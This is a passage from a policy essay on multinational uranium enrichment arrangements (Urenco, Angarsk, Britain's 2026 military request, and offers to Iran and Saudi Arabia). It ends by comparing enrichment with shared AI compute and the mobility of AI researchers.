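For a multinational centre, then, withholding the technology protects the supplier's commercial lead better than it prevents proliferation. It still slows a state down. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes that export controls force a state to develop its own machines and solve the problems that arise, and can keep it from building high-performance ones. The delay is useful if other governments can use it to discover the programme or change the state's mind. But a state that buys abroad leaves traces. Montgomery points out that Western intelligence services followed Khan's network through the parts it shipped. A complete refusal to sell could push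 a determined state to make everything at home, where a small programme would be harder to notice.

The protection that scarce skills provide also weakens over time. MacKenzie describes how skills people once had to learn are built into instruments and software that anyone can buy, although he thought Iraq's experience showed that buyers still needed skilled staff to use them. A sealed plant adds to the supply of such staff because its operators learn to run a large and exacting technical organisation, an ability that Kemp and Hymans agree is scarce. A centre like Angarsk, where foreign members never work in the plant, passes on less of this ability, but its members also get less for their money.

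### What AI researchers carry with them

An AI company has to protect both its knowledge of how to train models and the model weights, and skill matters differently for each. The training knowledge is spread across code, records and the memories of staff, while the weights are a finished product. Someone who steals a centrifuge drawing still has years of engineering to do. Someone who steals weights needs chips and competent engineers to run them, but does not need to know how the model was made. MacKenzie's argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about training methods but hardly at all about weights.

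AI researchers move freely between companies and sometimes between countries. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent named Yao Shunyu, another former OpenAI researcher, as its chief scientist. Neither move needed approval from a body like Urenco's Joint Committee.

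Courts intervene mainly when someone takes documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while holding undisclosed ties to Chinese technology companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok model before leaving for OpenAI, and it sued OpenAI the next month. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. Hiring knowledgeable people is legal, and courts cannot easily separate a researcher's general skill from a former employer's secrets.

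Rivals can also rediscover a method without hiring anyone who used it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the details of its training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its approach. Within days a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a very small model. R1 is not a clear case of independent discovery, because OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also used distillation, and DeepSeek's staff were already experienced. Still, four months is much less than the four years the Soviet bomb took. Part of the explanation is probably the one MacKenzie gave for the later bomb programmes, that it helps to know something can be done.

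AI coding agents may now further reduce the need for experienced people. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs doubts similar claims about biological weapons. It notes that people have made them about each new tool since the 1980s, while the main obstacles have remained the need for tacit knowledge and the difficulty of combining many kinds of work. Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on nuclear proliferation, since it might speed up the design of centrifuge parts but might also help analysts find centrifuge plants.

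The sceptics' arguments are about physical work with materials that behave unpredictably. They apply less well to AI research, which is mostly software that coding agents can write, run and correct by themselves. A small team with good agents can do work that used to require hiring from a leading laboratory, so a state can now rent some of the skill it once had to recruit. People still direct much of the research, however, and agents cannot supply chips. If an agent runs on its owner's machines, the owner can also cut off access to it. The owner cannot do this once the agent's weights are public, just as it could not take back the skills of an engineer who had already left.

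### Clearances and employment contracts

Urenco's governments restrict who can see secret information through the Treaty of Cardiff's rules on clearance, need to know and citizenship. AI companies mostly rely on their own background checks, confidentiality agreements and internal limits on who can access the model weights and the most valuable code. They recruit from all over the world, so a citizenship rule like Cardiff's would exclude many of their researchers.

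Dividing a project into compartments also has a drawback, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy obstructs learning. That should apply to any research organisation, including one trying to keep ahead of its rivals. A centrifuge manufacturer with a mature design can accept slower learning more easily than a laboratory whose methods change every few months.

Neither system has much control over people after they leave. Clearance did not stop the German specialists from selling Urenco's secrets to Iraq, though Germany could at least prosecute Schaab for treason. In California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, the law voids almost all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Britain allows such agreements within limits, and Google DeepMind in London has used them to keep some departing staff from working for a rival for up to a year, three times as long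 as DeepSeek took to follow OpenAI's o1.

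## What stops a host country from taking over a shared plant

A host country already has the whole plant on its soil, whereas Khan and Schaab had to get centrifuge secrets out of a shared enterprise. The IAEA experts called it "breakout" when a host expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty (which ends its safeguards agreement), and runs the plant alone. They distinguished this from "going national", in which a host might leave the joint venture but stay in the treaty, and from the risk that a partner elsewhere might use what it had learned to build a plant at home.

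No host country is known to have diverted a shared enrichment plant to making nuclear weapons material, so the evidence on what would stop one comes mostly from treaty texts and how the plants work.

### Foreign staff and inspectors

Foreign staff can notice preparations for a takeover but cannot hold a plant against the host's police. Expelling them alerts their governments. It also removes their skills, which hurts a host that relied on foreigners for important jobs. This protection is weakest where the host's own people do everything, as at Eurodif and Angarsk. But the hosts of those plants, France and Russia, already had nuclear weapons, so their partners had more reason to worry about losing their uranium than about breakout.

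Inspection also mainly detects misuse rather than preventing it. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, IAEA inspectors check the uranium going in and out. They can also enter the cascade halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals for signs of enrichment above the declared level. Secrecy limits what they see, because the owner wants to protect its designs and the agency prefers its inspectors not to learn how to build a centrifuge. The IAEA experts suggested that safeguards at a shared plant could cover its essential components as well as its uranium.

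A state must give three months' notice before it leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the experts hoped that other governments would use that time to act. But they also estimated that an established plant might need only a few months to make enough HEU for one weapon, and governments can take much longer than that to respond. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions over its nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

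To make breakout less attractive, the experts proposed that a host could give up its right to leave the treaty, accept safeguards that continue after it leaves, or promise to return the equipment. A host that had given up the right to leave would be in breach as soon as it announced its withdrawal, so its partners would not have to wait for proof of a weapons programme.

### Leaving Urenco

Since 1981, any of the three Urenco governments has been able to leave the Treaty of Almelo on a year's notice. Article XV requires the partners to negotiate the consequences of a withdrawal promptly. Article XVII, in the UK Treaty Series text, keeps the rules on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards in force until the partners agree on replacements, so a departing government cannot escape them by refusing to negotiate.

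Article XVII does not mention the ban on competing with the joint companies, or the rule in Article IV that limits what a government may do with its partners' information. Unless the exit negotiations dealt with these restrictions, a former member could presumably sell enrichment independently. The Treaty of Cardiff is harder to leave. Its thirty-year term began in July 2006, according to the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), so no government can leave before July 2036 without the others' consent.

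These duties help restrain a government that wants to leave Urenco without damaging its reputation, but they would do little to stop one that had decided to build a bomb, because it would be breaking them anyway.

A more practical obstacle is the division of labour that Urenco adopted in 1993, with plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. The IAEA experts thought that if one country withdrew, a new national company could take over the local plant and keep it running, though with more difficulty and at greater cost. Its hardest tasks would be making and assembling centrifuge parts for new capacity, and restarting research.

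The effect would have differed from country to country, because under the 1993 division the Netherlands would have kept the factories and Britain would have had none. ETC, the jointly owned centrifuge maker, has since taken over manufacture and research, and any expansion depends on a steady supply of its machines. At Eunice, for example, the first three cascades of the current expansion started up in May, September and December 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

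But a host's existing plant has enough capacity to make a bomb. The plant at Almelo can do 5.1 million SWU a year, and one bomb's worth of HEU takes about a thousandth of that. Its centrifuges need no routine maintenance, so a Dutch government that seized the plant could probably run it for years without any new machines. The division of labour mainly hinders a state that wants a second plant, as Britain does.

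### The German proposal for an extraterritorial plant

The experts listed three kinds of site for a shared plant: a country that already has the technology, a country that does not, and land where special legal arrangements limit the host's jurisdiction. In May 2007 Germany proposed a site of the third kind, in what became known as the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project. Ruchkin describes a new international enrichment plant that the IAEA would operate on an extraterritorial site.

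The arrangement appealed to buyers because no enriching state could hold up their uranium by refusing an export licence. The host would have no legal authority over the plant, but it would still surround the site and could cut off the roads and electricity. International law also protected the American embassy in Tehran, which was nevertheless seized in 1979.

The reasons nobody built the plant seem to have been mostly commercial and political. The market was working and had spare capacity. The IAEA experts had warned in 2005 that a new joint plant might not be competitive, and that a subsidised one might disturb the market. G8 leaders said in June 2007 that they wanted to avoid unnecessary interference with existing markets. Potential customers also remained reluctant to limit their own right to enrich.

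The project needed a host willing to give up authority over part of its territory, investors for a very expensive plant, and a supplier of centrifuges. Russia's centre at Angarsk needed none of these because it could order from an existing plant. The IAEA's fuel bank later offered part of the same benefit without a new plant, by holding uranium that no enriching state owned.

### Britain's request of June 2026

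British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain made highly enriched uranium for military use at Capenhurst until 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which stopped producing it altogether in 1992 and has no plant that can make it. In November 2024 the British government announced that it was exploring ways to make reactor fuel for defence again. It promised in the UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) that any such production would be consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with Britain's voluntary 1995 moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons.

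On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked it to help. The fullest legal analysis is the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, which concludes that the treaties restrict military enrichment but do not make it legally impossible. The position depends on who runs the plant and what the uranium is for:

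| What Britain might do | Treaty of Almelo | Treaty of Cardiff |
|---|---|---|
| Make bomb material in Urenco's plant at Capenhurst | Forbidden | No additional rule for Britain |
| Make submarine fuel in Urenco's plant | Not forbidden, but the plant must stay under safeguards | No additional rule for Britain |
| Make submarine fuel in a separate state plant | Not explicitly forbidden, because the plant would not be commercial | Not forbidden, but Britain has no guaranteed supply of centrifuges |
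| Make bomb material in a separate state plant | Not explicitly forbidden to a state that already has nuclear weapons | Not forbidden to Britain, though France may not do it with ETC's machines |

The Treaty of Almelo bans the production of weapons-grade uranium only "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons", so it does not cover submarine fuel, even when that fuel is weapons-grade. The safeguards rule is also weaker for Britain than for its partners because Britain, as a nuclear-armed state, has a voluntary agreement with the IAEA. Under that agreement, it could legally withdraw military material made at Capenhurst from safeguards. The International Panel on Fissile Materials nevertheless thinks the partners would be unlikely to accept military production in a company founded for commercial enrichment.

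A separate plant would avoid that problem. The treaty's ban on enriching uranium outside the partnership covers only "commercial exploitation", and a government making fuel for its own navy would not be selling it.

Article IV of the Treaty of Almelo limits the use of partners' information, and the Treaty of Cardiff has a similar rule. This may be an objection to a British military plant, though the panel does not discuss it. Such a plant is hard to describe as part of the collaboration, so Britain may need an agreement that permits this use. Britain could also argue that buying finished machines from ETC is different from using its partners' information, but the Treaty of Cardiff counts the machines themselves as classified information.

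### Where the partners could still say no

The committees that supervise Urenco and ETC can stop technology from leaving the partner countries, but they have no explicit power to stop ETC from supplying a plant inside one of those countries. Urenco and Orano, Areva's successor, each own half of ETC. The International Panel on Fissile Materials suggests that the other governments could therefore tell their representatives in these companies to vote against supplying the centrifuges.

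France is best placed to block a sale, because Orano can use its half without anyone else's agreement. The Dutch government may be able to block one alone with its Urenco shares, depending on the companies' voting rules. The German government owns no shares, so it has no shareholder's vote.

Britain might respond by citing the Treaty of Cardiff's rule against discrimination by ETC. The rule covers "customers or plants" in the four countries but is subject to the rest of the treaty. The drafters probably had Urenco and its French competitor in mind, but a British state-owned plant would arguably count as a customer too.

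France has little reason to object. Its own enrichment plant uses ETC centrifuges and supplies uranium for French naval reactors, although those reactors run on low-enriched uranium. The panel considers a French objection extremely unlikely.

### The Dutch answer

The Dutch government replied on the day of Urenco's announcement. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, foreign minister Berendsen (2026) wrote that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence. The minister wrote that Urenco was therefore obliged to cooperate, that its involvement was compatible with international law, and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

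If the Dutch are right about the reservation, it may be the separate agreement that Article IV allows. But the letter does not specify where Britain recorded it, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials could not tell whether anyone had documented it at the time. A memo sent with the letter said that further details had to stay secret. The government gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval.

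Berendsen also does not say which article obliges Urenco to help. The obligation may come from the joint companies' duty under the Treaty of Almelo to fill orders from the three countries, which is not limited to civilian uses. But that duty covers enrichment services, not helping a government build its own plant. The claim of an obligation is convenient for the Dutch cabinet, because it means the cabinet does not have to defend the help as its own choice.

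### Germany's plan to buy a third of Urenco

The German government had not commented publicly on the request when the panel wrote. In August 2026, Urenco confirmed to a German newspaper that Britain wanted help at the Capenhurst site. Wyputta (2026) concluded in *Deutscher Urananreicherer* that the company was losing its purely civilian character.

Germany's plan to buy the third of Urenco that RWE and E.ON own emerged on 12 November during budget talks in the Bundestag, according to *Militärische Interessen* (2026) on umweltFAIRaendern, a campaign site opposed to nuclear power. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) gives a price of €4 billion. Stenlund's *Tysklands energiplan* (2026) reports that government sources described the aim as keeping a strategically important fuel producer under European control. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026)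 suggests that the government also has military aims.

Roderich Kiesewetter, a defence politician in the governing CDU, welcomed the plan (*Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes*, 2026). Mona Neubaur, the Green minister responsible for nuclear supervision in North Rhine-Westphalia, where the Gronau plant stands, said it stunned her. *Atomare Rüstung* (Wyputta, 2026) reports that she objected to spending so much money and to supporting a shift from energy to military uses. Anti-nuclear groups and Left party politicians also attacked the plan.

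The purchase would give Germany the shareholder's vote it now lacks, which could make it easier for Germany to refuse, though the reported motives for the purchase suggest otherwise. Britain has some leverage over the purchase because it can use its veto in the Joint Committee to block a change of ownership. Each government may want the other's consent at the same time.

### How far the promise binds Britain

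Britain asked its partners for help and has not expelled anyone or withdrawn from any treaty, so it has not broken out. The barriers to breakout are designed for a host that acts against its partners' wishes, and they have little effect when the partners agree.

The promise of peaceful use has also always bound the three countries unequally. It binds Germany and the Netherlands as states, but places almost no limits on what Britain may do outside the joint companies. Britain already had the bomb and a working centrifuge in 1970, which probably helped it keep that freedom. Its moratorium on producing material for weapons is voluntary. Because its submarines use weapons-grade uranium, Britain would also have to find some way to show that no newly produced material goes into warheads.

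Britain's need to buy centrifuges restrains it more than the treaties do. It no longer has a centrifuge industry, so the practical way to equip a military plant is to buy from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Britain's partners could refuse to sell. The Dutch have chosen not to refuse, because they regard the British navy's fuel as a contribution to their own security. Other countries that buy from Urenco may see the company's turn to military work differently, but they have no vote on it.

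## Why some states insist on enriching uranium themselves

A country that enriches its own uranium does not need a vote in Urenco or a share in the Angarsk centre. The IAEA experts listed distrust of suppliers, prestige and industrial benefits among the reasons for wanting that independence. Iran and Saudi Arabia have both used such arguments and claim a legal right to enrich, but neither has convinced its critics that it wants only reactor fuel.

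### What Article IV covers

The "inalienable right" in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". The article does not mention enrichment, and American officials have concluded from this that the treaty grants no right to enrich.

Argentina drew the opposite conclusion in *Multilateral nuclear fuel cycle arrangements* (2005), a working paper for the treaty's review conference that year. It argued that states have a general right to develop technology unless they agree to give it up, and that in this treaty they gave up only nuclear weapons. In Argentina's view, Article IV therefore confirms a right that states already had, and they keep it even though the text does not list enrichment.

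Argentina's reading fits the treaty better, since the treaty bans nuclear weapons but not enrichment plants. The IAEA has long inspected enrichment plants in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil without anyone calling them illegal. But the right depends on a state keeping its promises about weapons in Articles I and II. The UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006, after inspectors found years of undeclared nuclear work. The Council lifted that order under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and European governments brought it back in September 2025 over Iranian, Russian and Chinese objections.

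### Haves and have-nots

Some proposals made before the IAEA's 2005 report would have reserved enrichment for a group of countries or for multinational plants. Argentina objected that this would restrict states regardless of their record and leave the profits of a key technology to a few countries. It said a binding rule against national plants could work only if it applied to every state and every plant "without exception", which would include those of the nuclear-armed states.

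Argentina also doubted that the existing consortia were good models. They were commercial successes, but most of their members belonged to the same economic and political organisation and shared security policies, and some had nuclear weapons. Their record was therefore weak evidence that a shared plant could restrain states that distrusted each other. Argentina had an interest in this argument, because it could already enrich uranium, but it was right about Urenco's membership.

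Defenders of shared centres can reply that most states lose very little by not enriching. Saudi Arabia plans two reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each, which would need roughly 300,000 SWU a year. Urenco's current expansion alone will add more than eight times that capacity. Squassoni (2026) notes in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* that even the United States, the largest user of nuclear power, has found it cheapest to buy enrichment on the commercial market.

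Cheap fuel addresses the complaint about cost but not the one about status, because a country that buys fuel still depends on the countries that make it. Those countries show no sign of giving up their own plants. Britain went further than most by agreeing to enrich commercially only through Urenco, but it kept its military options.

Argentina proposed instead to enforce the existing inspections strictly and to restrict particular states "in specific and justified cases". That would be fairer than permanently dividing states into those that may enrich uranium and those that may not, but governments would have to agree on which states had broken the rules, and they have argued about Iran for more than twenty years.

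### Industry, prestige and an option on the bomb

The Saudi energy minister said in 2023 that his country would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and export some of the fuel. The Arms Control Association (2026) contrasts this plan with a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, which called Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. The industrial argument is weak for a country with no operating power reactor and no cheap ore, and prestige better explains the Saudi plan. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* lists regional standing among the main benefits of nuclear technology to Saudi Arabia.

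Governments seldom admit that they want the option of building nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia has come close. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". According to Squassoni, experts in Japan often conclude in private that their country's enrichment and reprocessing plants are a form of nuclear insurance. A state can keep such plants for decades without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

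An enrichment plant provides fuel, prestige and insurance all at once, so a government's stated reasons for wanting one are poor evidence of its motives. The offers the government turns down are better evidence. Iran has received several such offers.

### The offers to Iran

Iran proposed an international enrichment consortium in 2008. Western governments showed little interest, mainly because they opposed any enrichment in Iran, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. In 2023 Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, revived the idea of Iran and its Arab neighbours enriching uranium together. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, brought a version of it to talks with the United States in Oman in May 2025.

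By February 2026 the two governments had exchanged four main offers:

| Offer | Site of the plant | Foreign partners | What they would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian consortium, May 2025 | Iran | Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, perhaps with the United States | The plant, through representatives who would stay there permanently |
| American consortium, 31 May 2025 | Unclear in the text, but the United States wanted it outside Iran | In theory the United States, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar and Turkey | The results of monitoring by the IAEA and the United States |
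| Iranian national programme, February 2026 | Iran | None reported | Whatever broad IAEA oversight revealed |
| American gift of fuel, February 2026 | None in Iran | None | Nothing, because Iran would only receive fuel |

Under the Iranian consortium, Iran would have enriched uranium to the low levels used in power stations and shared it with its Arab partners. The reported terms did not specify how the partners would divide the shares, or whether their representatives could look inside a centrifuge. At Urenco and Eurodif, the partners settled both questions from the start.

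The American version came from an Omani suggestion, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*. It also left unsettled the shares and access to the technology. Its detailed terms covered Iran's own plants. According to Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, Iran would have to limit enrichment to 3% for a time, stop work at its underground sites, and build no more capacity than civilian use required. The United States also floated a simpler exchange, in which it would recognise Iran's right to enrich and Iran would fully suspend enrichment.

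A consortium would have let the American government say that Iran no longer enriched uranium, because a group of countries supervised the work, while Iran could say that enrichment continued at the same plant. But this depended on where the plant was. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might "warrant consideration", while one outside was "certainly doomed to fail".

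Both governments had good reasons for their position. A plant in Iran would have left the machines with the state the others feared, and foreign staff can report a takeover but cannot prevent one. With a plant abroad, Iran would have been a shareholder in another country's industry, as it had been in Eurodif, from which it never received any uranium.

Iran also differed from France and Russia as a host because it had enrichment technology but no nuclear weapons, and its proposed partners had neither. Foreign representatives who learned much at the plant could have brought knowledge of how to enrich uranium back to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but if they learned little, they would have been less able to notice that something was wrong.

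### From the strikes of June 2025 to the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, while the talks were under way, and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites nine days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran stopped the IAEA from visiting the bombed sites.

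Talks resumed in 2026 and reached a third round in Geneva on 26 February. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on recordings of briefings by the American envoy, Steve Witkoff. Iran offered to stop enriching for several years and then resume on a scale that matched the research reactors it planned to build. It would enrich to 20% in up to 30 cascades of its IR-6 centrifuges, without stockpiling enriched gas. It also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%. The United States wanted no enrichment at all, the dismantling of Iran's nuclear sites and the removal of its enriched uranium.

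Davenport thought the offer was too loose to reliably keep Iran from building a bomb, but that it was probably not Iran's final position. A rough calculation supports her first point. If each cascade held about 170 machines, as Iran's earlier ones did, and each machine produced 8 to 10 SWU a year, the 30 cascades would produce 41,000 to 51,000 SWU a year. That is less than half of what one large power reactor needs, but enough to make HEU for seven to nine bombs from natural uranium.

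Witkoff then offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors. By his account, the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that they only wanted to enrich. Davenport thinks the refusal was predictable, because Iran regards enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and had little reason to trust the supplier. The United States had left the 2015 deal in 2018 although Iran was complying with it, and had joined the bombing of Iran in 2025 during negotiations. American fuel would also have required a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block.

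Witkoff considered it suspicious that Iran's research reactor in Tehran already had seven or eight years' worth of fuel. Davenport suggests that Iran kept so much partly because it had struggled to obtain fuel in the past. The fuel posed little danger, since it contained too little uranium for a bomb and Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further.

Distrust explains why Iran refused American fuel better than it explains Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the level power stations use. Iran probably wanted bargaining power and the option of a weapon as well as independence, but that does not mean it had decided to build one. The IAEA's director general said in March 2026 that the agency saw no "structured" weapons programme. America's director of national intelligence testified that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme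 and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. On the American account, Iran was insisting on a right to enrich that it could not use at the time.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after the Geneva meeting.

### The position in late 2026

A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline, as Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports.

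Since then the two sides have argued mainly about Iran's existing uranium and what must happen before they discuss it. In September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reported that Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. By November, Iranian officials were publicly ruling out any transfer. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council did so in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Ten days later, Araghchi called a deal feasible if the uranium stayed in Iran, according to Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026).

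Iran also sent the United States a new nuclear proposal, but would discuss it only after the Americans met seven demands, a senior official said in Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Qatar suggested that, on the first day, the United States lift its naval blockade and release some frozen Iranian money, while Iran let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites. On the second day, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and talks on the uranium would follow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran's nuclear program, officials say* (2026).

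In early December the strait was still closed. Araghchi said that Iran did not trust the United States but would enter technical talks if the Americans met the seven demands or took steps to build confidence (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). The publicly known terms of the recent proposals do not include a consortium.

### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

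In July 2026, between the memorandum with Iran and its deadline, the United States signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead to enrichment there. Before any enrichment is allowed, the two governments will spend two years jointly studying whether it makes commercial sense and what proliferation risks it carries. If they then agree in writing, uranium may be enriched to up to 5% in Saudi Arabia. A second study could raise the limit to 20%.

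The United States will not share certain data, such as centrifuge designs, and any development or demonstration of the technology during the study will take place in America. One contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's analysis concludes that the United States can effectively veto Saudi enrichment, partly because the agreement in effect requires Saudi Arabia to work only with American companies.

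Press reports describe a sealed plant that American companies would build and run. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) points out that the published text does not contain these terms. They may be in two side letters that remain secret. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia must wait ten years before enriching on its own or with another supplier.

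The published terms do not provide for joint ownership, although American law gives a reason to consider it. Squassoni explains that exporting enrichment equipment triggers a section of the Arms Export Control Act unless the plant is under multilateral auspices and management. She thinks IAEA inspections might count as multilateral auspices, but that multilateral management would be harder to claim. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* proposes that Saudi Arabia instead invest in an enrichment plant in the United States, an arrangement that would resemble Eurodif.

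A sealed plant would raise practical problems in Saudi Arabia that did not arise in France. The Saudi nuclear regulator might need classified information to judge whether the plant was safe, as a few American regulators have. IAEA inspectors also insist on entering the cascade halls, so Squassoni asks whether the Saudis would accept seeing less of a plant on their own soil than foreign inspectors do.

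The seal would not prevent Saudi Arabia from seizing the plant, and modern centrifuges would make a seizure more dangerous. The American centrifuges she considers a possible choice each produce about 350 SWU per year. At that rate, sixteen of them could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in a year, while fueling the two planned Saudi reactors would take more than 800.

Critics object most to the inspection terms. Saudi Arabia has refused the Additional Protocol, which buyers are supposed to accept under the suppliers' guidelines. It and the United States instead agreed on a special arrangement that lets the IAEA visit sites connected with American cooperation at 24 hours' notice. The arrangement apparently gives inspectors no right to enter undeclared sites, where a secret plant would be. The Arms Control Association also warns that other suppliers may now ignore the guidelines for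 their own allies. FDD wants Congress to reject the agreement unless it bars enrichment and requires the protocol.

Supporters answer that Saudi Arabia could otherwise turn to China or Russia, which might impose weaker conditions, but there is no public evidence that either has offered it enrichment. The better defence is that the agreement postpones the decision, probably until after Donald Trump's presidency, and ties Saudi Arabia to American suppliers in the meantime.

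Trump has said that there will be no enrichment and that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains neither condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect in December 2026, though the Democrats' new majorities in Congress could still obstruct it.

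### The Emirates' promise and its exit clause

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, made a binding promise in its 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and to buy fuel on the international market. American officials call this the "gold standard". Saudi Arabia's refusal to make the same promise was the main reason its own agreement took so long.

The Emirates had no enrichment plant to close or workforce to dismiss, and it had several possible suppliers. Iran had spent decades and a great deal of political effort on its centrifuges, and it kept the knowledge after it lost the plants. Existing capability therefore helps explain why the Emirates gave up enrichment and Iran would not, but it does not explain why Saudi Arabia, which has no enrichment plant either, also refused.

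Saudi Arabia's refusal to renounce enrichment probably stems from its rivalry with Iran. The Saudi government has promised to match an Iranian bomb, so it has an obvious reason not to give up enrichment while Iran insists on keeping it. Trust in the supplier doesn't explain the refusal, because Saudi Arabia was willing to rely on the United States for thirty years, whereas Iran would not accept American fuel even as a gift.

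The Emirates made a binding promise not to enrich uranium, but on the assumption that the rest of the region would be held to the same rule. Their agreement lets them reopen the terms if another state in the region gets a more favourable deal, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Saudi agreement could give the Emirates grounds to do so.

An expert quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the new US-Saudi nuclear agreement* says American policy against the spread of enrichment has been successful and was "imposed on friends and enemies alike", including South Korea and Taiwan. Washington now applies it less evenly. In November 2025 Trump dropped American opposition to South Korean enrichment, and the two governments are negotiating its scope, without any transfer of American technology. Iran has long objected to limits that other states without nuclear weapons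 do not face. Trump has suggested that Iran stop enriching for 15 to 20 years, while Saudi Arabia might be allowed to enrich after two.

A regional consortium could have given Iran, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates the same rules. Separate agreements with the United States make such a consortium harder to negotiate, because a government that expects to get better terms by negotiating alone has less reason to accept common ones.

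## Proposals to share AI on the pattern of enrichment

The comparison between uranium enrichment and AI training comes from researchers who wanted to show that governments could control advanced AI. Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, and for the most capable models it requires enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argued that uranium and chips, the inputs to enrichment and training, are both hard to produce and possible to track. Both processes are slow and expensive, and the product of either can be safe or dangerous.

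Chips are only loosely comparable to uranium. They are more like centrifuges, since they process data much as centrifuges process uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes two more limits that Sastry and colleagues recognised themselves. Chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect than nuclear material, and the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

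### A shared cluster in the United States

Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, turned the comparison into a plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper proposes national rules for the largest training runs, an international agency to set and check standards, and an agreement not to export large quantities of advanced chips to states that fail those standards. The part closest to a shared enrichment plant is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would jointly build a computing cluster and train frontier models, the most capable of their time.

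The main reason to share is cost. Belfield projected that by 2030 one training run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The partners would promise to buy the next generation of chips, build a pilot cluster, and pay for larger ones only if the pilot worked. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership. Private developers would then have to join it or train smaller models.

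The cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard it. Belfield considers giving each member a veto, an equal vote, or a vote partly weighted by its contribution, but expects Washington to reject all three because other members could block or outvote it. More likely, the American government would make the decisions and inform or consult its allies. The allies could also leave, which is a serious threat because Dutch and Taiwanese companies supply machines and chips that the project could not do without.

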